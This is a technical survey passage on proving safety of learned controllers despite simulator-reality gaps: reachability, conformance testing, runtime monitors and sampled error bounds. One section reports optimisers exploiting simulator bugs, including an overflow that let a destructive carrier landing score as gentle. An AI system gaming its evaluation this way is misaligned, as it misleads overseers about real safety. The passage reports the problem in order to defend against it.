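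Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how quickly runs that start close together separate under trained controllers. They used three reinforcement learning algorithms, which train a controller by trial and error to collect reward, on seven simulated tasks. With no control, small differences neither grew nor shrank on average. On the four harder tasks, in which a two-legged walker or a running "cheetah" has to move or stand, the differences grew exponentially under controllers from all three algorithms. Even with both runs in the same simulator, and therefore no model error, changing the walker's torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a visibly different run after 50 steps.

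The results were better on the simplest tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, where two of the algorithms learned controllers that made nearby runs converge. So training can produce something like contraction, at least when the goal is to hold the machine at a fixed point. But these results are averages over sampled runs, and a contraction proof has to cover every pair of states.

A controller can be safe even if its runs diverge. The walker's runs separated but stayed within a limited region, which mathematicians call chaos. If that whole region is safe, the walker is safe, even though no simulated run predicts where its legs will be. Comparing reachable sets could still work here, but comparing each real run with the simulated run from the same measured starting state would not.

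### Discrepancy functions and contraction metrics

A discrepancy function bounds the distance at time t between two runs of the same system that start from different states. Despite the name, it doesn't compare a simulator with reality. It helps with the coverage premise because it lets one simulated run represent all the runs that start nearby. A tool simulates from the centre of a small set of starting states and widens the resulting trace by the discrepancy function. If the widened trace avoids the unsafe region, every run that starts in the set is safe. Otherwise the tool splits the set and repeats the check on each part.

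The simplest discrepancy function is the initial distance times e^(Lt). *Road to safe autonomy with data and formal reasoning* (2017) warns that even a moderately large L makes the tubes grow so rapidly that a huge number of splits is needed. With L = 2, keeping a tube within 0.5 m for 5 s requires starting points less than 0.05 mm apart. Covering one metre at that spacing takes about 22,000 simulations in one dimension, and covering one metre in each of four dimensions takes more than 10¹⁷.

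In *Bounded Verification with On-the-Fly Discrepancy Computation*, Fan and Mitra (2015) therefore compute a separate rate for each stretch of a simulation. They first find a rough region containing all the nearby runs, then use the equations' derivatives to bound how fast runs there separate or converge. Stretches where runs converge can offset stretches where they separate. They also extend the method to systems that receive different inputs, so an engineer could in principle treat the model error as an input and bound the model's distance from the real machine. The verification tool C2E2 builds on discrepancy functions of this kind. It needs the system's equations, which include the network when the controller is learned.

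DryVR, a later tool, needs only a simulator it can run. It fits an exponential discrepancy function to a sample of traces. *DRYVR* (2017) reports that functions fitted to more than 10 traces were correct at 96% of the points in 1,000 test traces, and those fitted to more than 20 at over 99.9%. But the safety guarantee holds only if the function is correct everywhere, and a neural network's decision boundary may occupy so little of the state space that none of 20 traces comes near it.

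One way to bound this growth is to find a contraction metric, a way of measuring distance, possibly different at each state, in which all runs converge exponentially. Two runs may move apart in metres for a while and still converge in a metric that, for example, gives speed more weight than position. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) explains how to search for such a metric with convex optimisation, much as solvers search for simulation functions of linear systems. In *A Theoretical Overview of Neural Contraction Metrics for Learning-based Control*, Tsukamoto, Chung and colleagues (2021) train a neural network to represent the metric. They treat modelling errors as outside disturbances and obtain an explicit bound on how far the machine strays from its target path.

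This is probably the most attractive remedy where it applies, because the bound doesn't grow with the length of the run. But the method designs the controller together with the metric, so it is much less useful to someone who already has a trained network and wants to know whether its loop contracts. The bound also contains g, which somebody still has to measure.

### Reachability tools for neural-network loops

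Reachability tools estimate all the states the closed loop can reach. They start with a set of states, bound the commands the network can give anywhere in that set, work out where the machine can be one control step later, and repeat. Each step overestimates the set somewhat, and the next step starts from that overestimated set.

Much of the overestimate comes from losing the relation between the state and the command. If x lies between −1 and 1 and the controller outputs −x, then x plus the command is always zero. A tool that stores only the two ranges computes a range of −2 to 2 for the sum. Better tools keep formulas that link the command to the state, and Akinwande and colleagues' tool, CLIPPER, can also preserve such links across time steps.

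The tools have become good at small problems. One of the competition's benchmarks is an adaptive cruise controller, a network with five layers of 20 neurons. The car in front suddenly slows, and the tools must prove that the following car keeps a safe distance for 5 s, for every starting position and speed in a given range. All four tools prove this in about three seconds or less.

Larger problems are harder to verify. One tool took 33 s on a drone with 12 state variables, while another divided the starting states into 1,024 pieces and took almost an hour. A third could finish only with a range of starting positions and velocities a hundred times smaller. No tool has solved the spacecraft docking benchmark, though simulated runs look stable. According to Sasaki and colleagues, no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons, five hidden layers or 12 inputs, so none can take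 a camera image as input. CLIPPER, tested on discrete-time versions of similar problems, proved six of the eight specifications that hold, over 20 to 50 steps. Akinwande and colleagues write that the best solvers do not yet handle the networks and dynamics of real autonomy applications.

How a controller is trained can make it easier to verify. In a navigation benchmark, the tool CORA took 412 s to verify a controller trained in the standard way and 2.3 s to verify one trained to behave consistently across small sets of states.

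Proofs about unlimited time need a different approach, because the overestimates compound. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug delivery system, describes one called VerSAILLE. Engineers first prove that any controller that stays within certain limits is safe forever, then check that the network always stays within them. The second check concerns the network alone, so no error builds up over time. VerSAILLE's developers demonstrated it on aircraft collision avoidance.

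These are all proofs about equations. To extend one to a real machine, engineers must add a disturbance at least as large as the model error. The competition's car-like benchmark includes an error term, but it never exceeds 0.0001 in the equation for the car's acceleration. A larger, more realistic term would make the reachable sets grow faster.

### Expected reward instead of distance

Reinforcement learning has its own version of the growth bound, the simulation lemma of Kearns and Singh (2002). It concerns the average reward that a controller collects, instead of the distance between runs. Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and a reward t steps ahead counts γᵗ times as much as one now, so the total is at most 1/(1 − γ). Let ε_R be the largest error in the simulator's rewards. Let ε_T be the largest error in its probabilities for the next state, added up over all possible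 next states. As Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, state it, the controller's expected totals in the simulator and in reality differ by at most

ε_R/(1 − γ) + γε_T/(2(1 − γ)²).

The bound grows with the square of the time horizon, roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, instead of exponentially. With γ = 0.99 and perfect rewards, an ε_T of 0.01 gives a bound of 49.5 out of a possible 100. An ε_T of 0.1 gives 495, which is uninformative because the error cannot exceed 100. Lobel and Parr note that the lemma keeps adding errors after the simulator has misplaced all the probability. They instead track how much the real and simulated probabilities still overlap, which is at least (1 − ε_T/2)ᵗ after t steps. Their bounds for the two cases are 33 and 83, and they prove that no smaller bound holds in general.

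The overlap formula also applies to safety if we treat a crash as a state that the system never leaves. If ε_T is 0.001, the real and simulated chances of a crash within 50 steps differ by at most 2.5 percentage points. That bound would be useful for estimating how often a warehouse robot drops boxes, but it's far too coarse for fatal car accidents.

The lemma also doesn't distinguish small errors from large ones when the simulator has no randomness. If such a simulator puts the car one millimetre from where it really goes, the two predictions don't overlap, and ε_T takes its largest possible value, 2. The lemma suits systems with a modest number of distinct states, or with enough noise to blur small errors.

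*A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a second version, for models learned from data. One term measures the model's error on the data. Another measures how much the new controller's behaviour differs from that of the controller that collected the data, which is the tyre problem expressed in probabilities. The error again compounds quadratically, which the survey gives as the reason some researchers run learned models for fewer than ten steps at a time.

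Bisimulation also has a probabilistic form. In *Distillation of RL Policies with Formal Guarantees via Variational Abstraction*, Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2021) start from a trained controller and learn a finite-state model of its environment, along with a simplified copy of the controller that runs on the model. They bound the bisimulation distance between the model and the environment using errors that one can estimate from the controller's own runs. A standard checking program can then compute, for example, the probability of reaching a goal safely. Unlike the tools above, this approach doesn't require the environment's equations. However, the errors are averages over the states the controller usually visits, so a rare bad state hardly affects them.

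### Why training finds the simulator's errors

So far we have assumed that the controller is fixed and that the simulator's errors are unrelated to how it was trained. But a controller trained in the same simulator used to validate it has had millions of chances to learn behavior that scores higher because of those errors.

The chosen controller's simulated score would be somewhat inflated even if the simulator's errors were random. Suppose ten controllers would each score 10 in reality, and the simulator shifts each score up or down by 1 at random. The errors average zero, but the best simulated score will almost certainly be 11, and the developers keep a controller with that score. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this inflation the simulation optimisation bias. They prove that the bias is never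 negative for a controller optimised on a finite sample of simulator settings. To limit it, they train on randomised simulators and stop only when the estimated remaining bias is small enough.

Search can also find outright bugs in a simulator. In the 1990s, the engineer Robert Feldt used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies and selects programs, to design software that brakes aircraft landing on a carrier. Lehman, Clune and colleagues describe the result in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018). The algorithm found almost perfect solutions surprisingly quickly, by producing a force so large that the number overflowed the computer's memory and the simulator recorded it as zero. The simulator therefore gave the highest score for gentleness to a landing that would have destroyed a real aircraft. Feldt's software was not a neural network, but reinforcement learning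 also favours controllers that score well in the simulator. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) describes exploiting tiny inaccuracies as a well-known failure of controllers trained in learned simulators.

Engineers could underestimate g if they measure the simulator's error on ordinary driving before training the controller. Over a billion steps, training steers the controller towards states where the simulator's errors raise its score, and ordinary driving may contain few of those states. The 2026 paper proposes training the simulator against an opponent that searches for the controller whose real and simulated scores differ most. This should remove the errors that are easiest to exploit, but only those that the opponent finds and the real data can reveal. Whatever the training method, the growth bound needs the error along the finished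 controller's own path, so engineers have to measure the error again after training ends.

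## Testing a simulator against measurements of the real machine

Engineers have to run the real machine to measure the simulator's error for a finished controller. Because the recordings leave out internal states such as the slip of each tyre, engineers can't use simulation relations, and practical methods compare only outputs. *Report on Conformance Testing in the Development Process* (Rausch and Oehlerking, 2018) surveys the conformance relations available for this comparison. Each one specifies how a model must resemble the real system for a certain class of properties to carry over from the model to the system.

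### Comparing whole traces

Trace conformance is the strictest relation that uses outputs alone. It requires every output trace that the real machine can produce for a given input to also be a trace of the model for that input. The input might be a planned path or a series of commands. Any property that holds for all the model's traces, including timed properties written in signal temporal logic, then holds for all the machine's traces, and engineers don't have to subtract a margin.

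A deterministic simulator fails this test because it produces one trace per input, while a real machine never repeats a trace exactly. The model therefore has to be non-deterministic. To check a recording, the tester must find a set of choices, such as the strength of a gust or the amount of grip, with which the model reproduces the whole recording. No algorithm can do this for every hybrid system, but for Rausch and Oehlerking's model of a car, the tester can do it by checking whether some numbers lie within intervals.

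The obvious relaxation is to let the two traces differ by up to ε at each moment. This ε is the same as the discrepancy bound δ, so it reduces the safety margin in the same way.

### A ball that lands late

Suppose someone drops a real ball 0.02 s later than in the simulation, and the two balls otherwise behave identically. The simulated ball hits the ground at 4 m/s and rebounds at 3 m/s. At that moment the real ball is about 8 cm above the ground. For the next 0.02 s the simulated ball rises at about 3 m/s while the real one falls at about 4 m/s, so if the outputs include velocity, ε has to be about 7 m/s. Halving the delay would halve the height error and the duration of the velocity error, but the velocity error would still be about 7 m/s. A bound that large is useless for the rest of the run, when the velocities differ by only about 0.2 m/s.

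Timing errors therefore need their own tolerance. *Towards an Approximate Conformance Relation for Hybrid I/O Automata* (Mohaqeqi and Mousavi, 2016) gives Abbas and Fainekos's earlier definition of (τ, ε)-closeness. Two traces are (τ, ε)-close if every moment t in either trace has a moment s in the other such that t and s are at most τ apart and the outputs at those moments are at most ε apart. For the late ball, τ = 0.02 s and ε = 0 are enough, because the real ball is always where the simulated one was 0.02 s earlier.

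Both tolerances weaken the property that carries over from the model to the real machine. In Rausch and Oehlerking's example, the model's velocity is greater than 10 at all times from 1 to 3. This proves only that the real velocity is greater than 10 − ε from 1 + τ to 3 − τ, an interval that is empty if τ is greater than 1.

The order of events can also change, because each moment is matched separately. If a steering wheel flicks left and then right within τ, its trace counts as close to that of a wheel that flicks right and then left. Skorokhod conformance prevents this by stretching and squeezing the time axis of one trace while keeping its moments in order. It uses a single number ε to limit both the time shift and the output error. Timed rules carry over in a relaxed form, but the distance between traces depends heavily on the units. With time in seconds, the late ball's distance from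 the simulated one is 0.02. With time in milliseconds, the same shift would count as 20, so the best match leaves the trace unshifted and has an error of about 7. A similar relation, ε-δ-similarity, also preserves the order but keeps the two tolerances separate, which seems more sensible for most machines.

These relations can also miss events that don't show up in the compared outputs. Mohaqeqi and Mousavi point out that a thermostat that never sends its OFF signal can still satisfy (τ, ε)-closeness if the temperatures stay close. The observation premise fails in this case. They propose treating each such signal as an output that jumps between zero and infinity, so that a missing signal violates closeness for every finite ε.

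### Reachset conformance

Reachset conformance is weaker than trace conformance, because different model traces may match the real one at different moments.

*Reachset Conformance Testing of Hybrid Automata* (Roehm, Oehlerking and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the difference between matching traces and matching reachable sets with an extreme case. The real output is a sine wave between −0.5 and 0.5 that can start at any phase. The model's output is constant and can take any value between −1 and 1. The model can't reproduce any real trace, but its reachable set always contains the real system's, so we can correctly conclude from it that the real output never exceeds 1. We would also conclude, falsely, that the real output never changes. Properties of the reachable set at given times carry over from the model to the real system, but properties that depend on how one output follows another generally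 don't.

For safety this is enough. Write Rₜ(S) for the real system's reachable set at time t and Rₜ(M) for the model's, both under the same input. Reachset conformance means that

Rₜ(S) ⊆ Rₜ(M)

for every input and every t. Roehm and colleagues proved in 2022 that this holds exactly when every safety property carries over from the model to the real system. The proof is short. Suppose first that conformance holds and the model never reaches the unsafe set Bₜ. Every real output at time t is also a possible model output, so it isn't in Bₜ either. Now suppose that every safety property carries over, and let Bₜ be everything the model cannot reach at time t. The model avoids this set by definition, so the real system must avoid it too. Every real output is therefore one that the model can reach.

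So no weaker relation can carry over every safety property. A weaker relation could be enough if the only concern is hitting one particular wall, because a model that misses some real behaviour far from that wall may still correctly predict whether the machine hits it.

The property carries over without subtracting ε, because the model now includes the error. For the late ball, engineers could let the release time vary from 0 to 0.02 s. Just after the first impact, the reachable set would then contain both falling and rising balls. Roehm and colleagues describe another ball, whose acceleration can differ from 8.5 m/s² by up to p₁ and whose rebound speed is between 0.75 − p₂ and 0.75 + p₂ times its impact speed. Engineers would choose p₁ and p₂ from measurements of a real ball.

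### Looking for a counter-example

The test has three steps:

1. Run the real machine under a chosen input and record its outputs.
2. Compute a set that contains everything the model can reach at each recorded time.
3. Look for a recorded output outside that set.

The recordings show only part of what the machine can do, and the computed set is usually larger than what the model can do. Both can only hide counter-examples, so any that the test finds is genuine. The test must also allow for sensor error. Suppose the set for a car's lateral position runs from 1.8 to 2.2 m and the sensor is accurate to 5 cm. A reading of 2.23 m doesn't refute the model, because the true position could be 2.18 m, but a reading of 2.27 m does, because the true position must be at least 2.22 m.

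With several outputs, the test has to check every direction. CORA, one of the reachability tools from the previous section, stores each set as a zonotope, which consists of a centre c plus all sums λ₁g₁ + … + λₘgₘ, with each λ between −1 and 1. In the direction of a unit vector d, the set extends as far as

d·c + |d·g₁| + … + |d·gₘ|.

A reading x is outside if d·x exceeds this value for some direction d, and a solver can find the direction in which the excess is largest. If no reading is outside, the smallest distance from a reading to the edge shows how close the model came to failing.

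An oversized computed set can hide a real failure of the model. Rausch and Oehlerking face a similar problem when they replace their car model with a polynomial approximation. They argue that the replacement is harmless as long as engineers use the same approximation for both the test and the safety proof. That seems right, since the proof then requires only that the approximation contain the real behaviour.

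A single reading outside the set refutes conformance, but no number of readings inside it can prove conformance, because the machine may behave differently on the next run or under another input. Engineers can at least test where failure is most likely. Rausch and Oehlerking tried this with a detailed 26-variable simulation in place of the real car, because they wanted quick results. They fitted a six-variable model to 32 extreme versions of three manoeuvres. For each manoeuvre, they then ran 500 random versions and 500 more chosen by an optimiser to come as close as possible to refuting the model. The optimiser came closer than random testing did, but none of the 3,000 tests refuted the model. Among the extreme single lane changes, the one closest to failing took 12 s, the slowest allowed, although one would have expected the 4 s version to be harder.

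They also tried to estimate the probability that a randomly chosen version of a manoeuvre would fail after all this testing. The estimate depends on how smoothly one assumes the results vary between tested cases, and changing that assumption can produce any value between 0 and 1 from the same tests.

### Twenty runs of a real car

Roehm and colleagues applied the method to an automated Volkswagen Passat belonging to the German Aerospace Center, and describe theirs as the first work to show reachset conformance for a real vehicle. Satellite positioning and inertial sensors measured the car's position to about 5 cm and its heading to about 0.5°. It drove four manoeuvres at 10 m/s (36 km/h), with a lateral acceleration of at most 2 m/s²:

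- a single lane change
- a double lane change, with 4 s in the left lane
- a fast double lane change, with no pause in the left lane
- a slalom

The car drove each manoeuvre five times. A run lasted 14 s on average, and the whole data set covers about 3 km. The car followed a path planned in advance, using a conventional tracking controller.

The model combined six equations for the car's motion with the same type of controller. Roehm and colleagues added an uncertain term to each of three equations, those for the car's two position coordinates and its rotation. They then searched for the limits on these terms that gave the smallest reachable sets still containing the measurements, allowing for sensor error. The resulting sets measured at most 0.22 m laterally and 0.47 m longitudinally. Roehm and colleagues consider this good enough for the driving tasks they tested, since with a lateral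 uncertainty of over 0.5 m the car could already be in the next lane.

In Rausch and Oehlerking's earlier analysis of the same car and manoeuvres, the measured runs of one manoeuvre differed by up to 0.12 m laterally and 0.16 m longitudinally at the same moment, so a model's sets must be at least that wide and long to contain them all. Their model had an uncertain term of up to 0.11 m/s in the direction of travel. If this error accumulated over 14 s, it would move the car by about 1.6 m in either direction, but the sets were never more than 0.40 m long. The tracking controller keeps steering the car back to its path, which is the contraction described in the previous section.

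The analysis also shows the practical advantage of reachset conformance. The car swayed slightly after changing lanes before settling. The reachable set only had to be wide enough to contain the sway, while a trace-conformant model would have had to reproduce it.

The measurements lie inside the 2022 model's sets because the search chose the limits so that they would. To find out whether such a model extends to new manoeuvres, Rausch and Oehlerking fitted theirs to three of the four manoeuvres and tested it on the fourth. It passed when they left out the single lane change or the ordinary double lane change, but failed when they left out the fast double lane change or the slalom. A safety proof would matter most for the fast double lane change, which drivers make to avoid obstacles.

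The experiment covers only one speed and no hard braking. The model's grip coefficient is fixed at 0.8, which is typical of dry asphalt, and the lateral acceleration used only about a quarter of that grip. On a wet road, the car might leave the computed sets. The experiment did not test perception, because the car received its path from a computer and never had to detect another vehicle. Because the controller was part of the loop, engineers would need new measurements to justify the same widths for a learned controller.

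### Robots, brakes and changed controllers

*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) notes that reachset conformance allows simpler models and smaller uncertainties than the stricter relations. In their November 2026 paper, Lützow and colleagues replace the search for those uncertainties with a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. For the cart with the unmodelled drift, this would mean finding the smallest drift limit that could explain every recorded run.

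The same program works for all three relations, with different constraints. For reachset conformance, the drift that explains the cart's position at one moment may differ from the drift that explains its position at the next. For trace conformance, a single history of drifts must explain the whole run. For simulation conformance, the program takes each measured state in turn and looks for a drift that leads to the next one.

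Lützow and colleagues tested the method on measurements from a six-joint KUKA industrial robot. Each test case was a window of only five time steps, 0.1 s apart. They filtered the recorded signals first, so their guarantees apply to the filtered signals, not the robot's exact motion. For reachset and trace conformance, they had to leave out uncertainty in the motor torques because it made their error estimates diverge. They state that finite data cannot certify the exact relations, so they instead bound the probability that a new test case falls outside the model.

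A related study of a car brake on a test bench shows that a change of controller can invalidate a fitted model. In *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026) recorded eight stops from 100 km/h at varying temperatures, including one with a wet brake and one with a corroded brake disc. They fitted a model to six of the stops, and its reachable sets also contained the other two. This is encouraging, but the wet and corroded cases were among the six used for fitting. Eight tests are also too few for a useful guarantee, as the researchers acknowledge, particularly since every stop used the same pressure command.

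They then doubled one of the gains of the controller that sets the brake pressure. In the next test, the pressure rose faster than the model allowed, and the measurements left the reachable sets between 0.2 and 0.4 s. A modest software change, on the same hardware, was enough to refute the model. They enlarged the uncertainties until the sets contained the new test, which raised the limit on one pressure term from 1.30 to 1.71 and the limit on the torque term from 0.27 to 0.73. Because they chose these limits to fit that test, further tests are needed to show whether the increase was large enough.

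The study also proves that reachset conformance survives when engineers connect models in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop, provided that the feedback uses only earlier outputs. One team could therefore test the hydraulics while another tests the friction. The study demonstrates this with a small neural network that models the hydraulic unit and was fitted without any knowledge of the unit's inner workings. The combined model's reachable sets are wider than those of a model fitted to the whole brake at once. In principle, the theorem could reduce the work of changing a learned controller, because engineers could connect the new network to a model of the car that they had already tested. But the car model must then conform for every command the new network might give, and eight stops with the same command are far too few to show that it does.

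### Checking the model while the machine runs

Tests before deployment can't prove conformance, so engineers can keep comparing the machine with the model during operation. A monitor compares live measurements with the model and switches to a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling over, if they disagree. Simpler versions are already common in industry. Rausch and Oehlerking describe diagnostic functions that compare a measured quantity with a model's prediction and treat a difference above a threshold as a possible defect. With a non-deterministic model, the monitor instead checks whether the measurement is among the outcomes the model allows.

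ModelPlex derives such monitors from the model used in the safety proof and proves them correct. As *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) explains, the monitor checks whether the model can go from the previous state to the current one in one control cycle. If it can't, the machine has done something that the safety proof doesn't cover. The paper extends the method to machines whose sensors reveal only part of the state.

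A ModelPlex monitor can also check the controller's decisions. According to *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019), this makes it possible to safeguard an unverified controller. This is attractive for neural networks because the monitor needs only the command, not an explanation of how the network chose it. The monitor can reject a bad command before the machine carries it out, but it detects a gust of wind or a patch of ice only from its effects.

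The cart shows how much time this can take. Its model allows a drift of at most 0.3 m/s, which can shift the cart by 2.7 cm in 0.1 s. If each position reading may be wrong by 1 cm, the monitor must accept differences of up to about 4.5 cm to avoid false alarms. A drift of 0.45 m/s, one and a half times the limit, shifts the cart by only 4.1 cm in 0.1 s and can go unnoticed in every cycle. If the drift continues, the cart ends up 22.5 cm from its simulated position and can hit a wall that the simulated cart avoided by 20 cm.

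Comparing readings one second apart would reveal this drift. Over that time the drift produces a difference of 19 cm, and the model allows about 14 cm, including sensor error. But by then the cart has used up almost all of its 20 cm margin. A monitor that compares readings over a longer period can detect smaller violations, but it leaves less time to respond.

The safe manoeuvre also depends on a model. A car travelling at 10 m/s can stop in about 6.4 m if the grip coefficient is 0.8, but needs about 17 m if it is 0.3. Gentle braking looks much the same on both surfaces, so the monitor may not raise an alarm until the car brakes hard. If hard braking is also the safe manoeuvre, the alarm comes too late to help. Engineers would have to plan for the lower grip from the start, for example by making the car drive more slowly in the rain.

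Monitors also depend on what the machine can measure. Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, argue that conventional monitors fail for machines that work from camera images. Checking a rule such as "the robot is near the obstacle" requires a position, which usually comes from another learned component that can itself be wrong. They propose comparing images directly. A pretrained network turns each camera image into a list of numbers, and the monitor measures how far that list is from those of reference images. In one of their examples, a gripper must not be holding an object, which the monitor checks by requiring the distance to stay at or below 0.409. Over four successive frames the distance rises from 0.327 to 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, so the alarm comes in the fourth frame, when the gripper has already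 grasped the object.

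## Discrepancy bounds estimated from samples

Measurements can refute a model but can't prove that it conforms, so a discrepancy bound estimated from them holds only with some probability. That probability can refer to a single time step or to a whole run. Single steps are much easier to measure, but safety depends on whole runs, which may contain hundreds of steps.

### The largest of N errors

When a condition must hold in infinitely many cases, scenario optimisation imposes it on a random sample of them, then bounds how often the resulting answer can fail in a new case. Akella and colleagues use this method to bound the per-step gap. They measure the simulator's error for N random states and commands and take the largest error as the bound.

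Let q be the error that a fraction ε of cases exceed. The largest of N sampled errors is smaller than q only if all N are, which has probability (1 − ε)ᴺ. So with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, new errors exceed the largest sampled error in at most a fraction ε of cases. For N = 600 and ε = 0.005, (1 − ε)ᴺ is 0.049, so the confidence is just over 95%. Kalra and Paddock use the same formula in their calculation for miles without a death.

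Akella and colleagues tried this on the small wheeled robots of the Robotarium, a laboratory at Georgia Tech, and on a four-legged robot. They simulated both kinds of robot as a point that moves at the commanded speed in the direction it faces and turns at the commanded rate. On the Robotarium, they estimated a gap of 0.198 per 0.033 s step from 600 measurements. A set of 2,400 measurements confirmed that at most 0.5% of errors exceed this value. On the four-legged robot, they took 100 measurements, enough for a bound that holds in 97% of cases with 95% confidence.

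They then looked for a controller that could handle random disturbances in the simulator up to the size of the gap. The wheeled robot had to reach one of three goals within 200 steps while avoiding ten fixed obstacles and three moving ones. The four-legged robot had one goal and five fixed obstacles. They tried at least ten sets of controllers for each robot and stopped when one had a success rate of at least 99% in simulation, with 95% confidence. Trying several sets gives a bad controller more chances to pass by luck, but a further 20,000 simulated scenarios for each final controller supported the result. On the hardware, without tuning, the wheeled robot succeeded in all 40 random tests and the four-legged robot in all 10.

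### From one step to a whole run

These successes are encouraging, but they don't follow from the bound, which covers only one step at a time. Over 200 steps, the 0.5% chances of a larger error add up to 100%, so without further assumptions the bound gives no guarantee for a whole run. Even if the errors were independent, the bound would hold throughout a run with probability 0.995²⁰⁰, or 37%. For the four-legged robot, whose bound holds with 97% probability at each step, this would fall to 0.2%.

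For a 95% guarantee over 200 steps, the chance of an error larger than the bound must be at most 0.025% per step. Establishing this takes about 12,000 measurements, only five times as many as Akella and colleagues collected on the Robotarium.

A bigger problem is that they draw each disturbance at random, evenly from all disturbances up to the size of the gap. Over a run, these disturbances largely cancel out, but real errors may not. A worn wheel could pull a robot 1 mm to the left at every step, which adds up to 20 cm after 200 steps if nothing corrects it, whereas random errors between −1 and 1 mm typically add up to only about 8 mm. A controller that measures its position can correct some of this drift, but testing it against random errors doesn't show that it can handle steady ones. The theorem shows only that the real next state probably lies among the disturbed simulator's possible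 next states.

The figure of 0.198 is also hard to interpret because it combines position errors in metres and heading errors in radians into one distance. If the error were all in position, it would be 30 times the 6.6 mm that is the most the wheeled robot can travel in a step. More likely it is mostly in heading, where 0.198 radians is about 11 degrees. But the disturbed simulator can also apply the full amount to position, and it is hard to see how the robot could avoid obstacles under disturbances that large. Separate bounds for position and heading would have been more useful.

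The hardware tests are weaker evidence than one might expect from the simulated 99%. With 95% confidence, forty successes in a row rule out only failure rates above about 7%, and ten rule out only those above 26%.

An earlier method avoids the problem of adding up steps by comparing whole runs. *Test and Evaluation of Quadrupedal Walking Gaits through Sim2Real Gap Quantification* (Akella, Ubellacker and Ames, 2022) computes the robustness value of each real and simulated run. It searches the test settings for the lowest average robustness in simulation and for the largest average difference between real and simulated robustness. Subtracting that difference from the lowest simulated average gives a lower bound on the real robot's average robustness in any setting. To save hardware runs, the method uses Bayesian optimisation, which fits a smooth function to the results so far and uses it to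 choose the next test.

The size of the gap depended on where the robot walked, so a bound measured in one environment may be wrong for another. The method also assumes a limit on how irregularly results vary between test settings. Finally, it bounds an average, which can be well above zero even if the robot falls in one run out of ten.

### Simulation-gap functions

A single number treats every state alike, although a simulator may be accurate at walking pace and poor in a sharp turn. Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2024), in *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps*, instead compute a simulation-gap function, which gives a separate bound on the next-step error for each state and command. There are four steps:

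1. Choose a grid of states so that every possible state is within a distance h of a grid point.
2. From each grid point, run both systems for one step under every available command, and record the difference between the two next states.
3. Fit a function that is never smaller than the recorded differences and otherwise as small as possible.
4. Add (L₁ + L₂)h, where L₁ and L₂ are the Lipschitz constants of the difference and of the fitted function.

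The last step covers the states between grid points. Moving from a grid point to a state within h of it can raise the true difference by at most L₁h and lower the fitted function by at most L₂h.

Sangeerth and colleagues say the result has "100% correctness guarantees". This is true if L₁ is correct, but they estimate L₁ from a finite number of samples, so they could miss a narrow spike in the error between grid points. If the robot can hit something, its velocity can change abruptly from one starting state to the next, and a finite L₁ may not exist.

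Their first example is a pendulum. Reducing h from 0.011 to 0.0056 cut the largest bound on the error in angular velocity from 0.20 to 0.066, and reducing h further to 0.0022 lowered the bound to 0.056. But halving h multiplies the number of grid points by 4 for the pendulum, which has two state variables, and by 4,096 for a drone with 12.

Sangeerth and Jagtap replace the fitted function with a neural network, which can follow the recorded differences more closely. But the network can also vary more steeply between grid points, which makes the added term larger. For a wheeled robot with only two state variables, the fitted errors were at most 0.11 m and 0.08 m along the two axes, and the added term was about 0.2 m. The total is roughly as far as the robot can travel along an axis in one step. Computing it took a day and a half.

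In all these examples, the more realistic system is another simulator, either Gazebo or PyBullet. Running the same procedure on a real robot would require placing the robot in thousands or millions of exact starting states.

### Runs that vary by chance

The 2024 method assumes that the realistic simulator always produces the same next state from the same state and command. In their 2026 paper, Sangeerth and colleagues tested a controller designed with the deterministic gap function in a version of Gazebo with random variation, which breaks this assumption. The controller drove a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot, 1,000 times from one starting state. The robot collided with an obstacle in 44 runs. With a controller designed using a new, stochastic gap function, it had no collisions in 1,000 runs.

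The new function bounds the distance between the model's prediction and the average next state in Gazebo, estimated from 1,000 repetitions of each step. The guarantee therefore covers only the average run. If half the runs pass a metre to the left of a safe path and half pass a metre to the right, the average run follows the path exactly, even if individual runs hit obstacles. The zero-collision result is better than the theorem guarantees, as the paper acknowledges, and it excludes collision rates above about 0.3% for that starting state. The paper leaves robustness for the true trajectory to future work.

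The published TurtleBot bound doesn't match the constants given for it. According to the paper's formula, the bound is the fitted function plus the grid term plus an allowance for estimating averages from samples. Leaving out the small terms that depend on the state and the command, the numbers are:

| | Fitted constant | Grid term | Sampling allowance | Sum | Published bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
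| x position (m) | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| y position (m) | 0.010 | 0.002 | 0.010 | 0.022 | 0.112 |
| Heading (rad) | 0.030 | 0.037 | 0.050 | 0.117 | 0.168 |

The published bounds are larger, so the mismatch makes them conservative. An allowance of 0.1 in each row would reproduce them almost exactly, which suggests that the paper misstates this constant. The 2024 paper contains a similar slip, since its pendulum bounds fit a grid with h = 0.0056 but the text gives 0.0022.

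More seriously, the paper states a confidence of 95.95%, but its own formula and constants give about 57%, or 85% with an allowance of 0.1. The true figure could be higher, because Sangeerth and colleagues deliberately overestimated the random variation. It could also be lower, because their inequality applies to one state and command at a time, while the fitted function needs the averages at all the grid points to be accurate at once.

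The amount of data is puzzling too. Covering the stated region with h = 0.017 takes at least 4.9 million grid points. With 441 commands and 1,000 repeats of each, that makes about two trillion simulated steps. Sangeerth and colleagues report collecting the data in 8.7 hours on one computer, which would require almost 70 million steps per second, far more than Gazebo can run. They may have sampled fewer states, perhaps because a robot on a flat floor moves much the same way everywhere.

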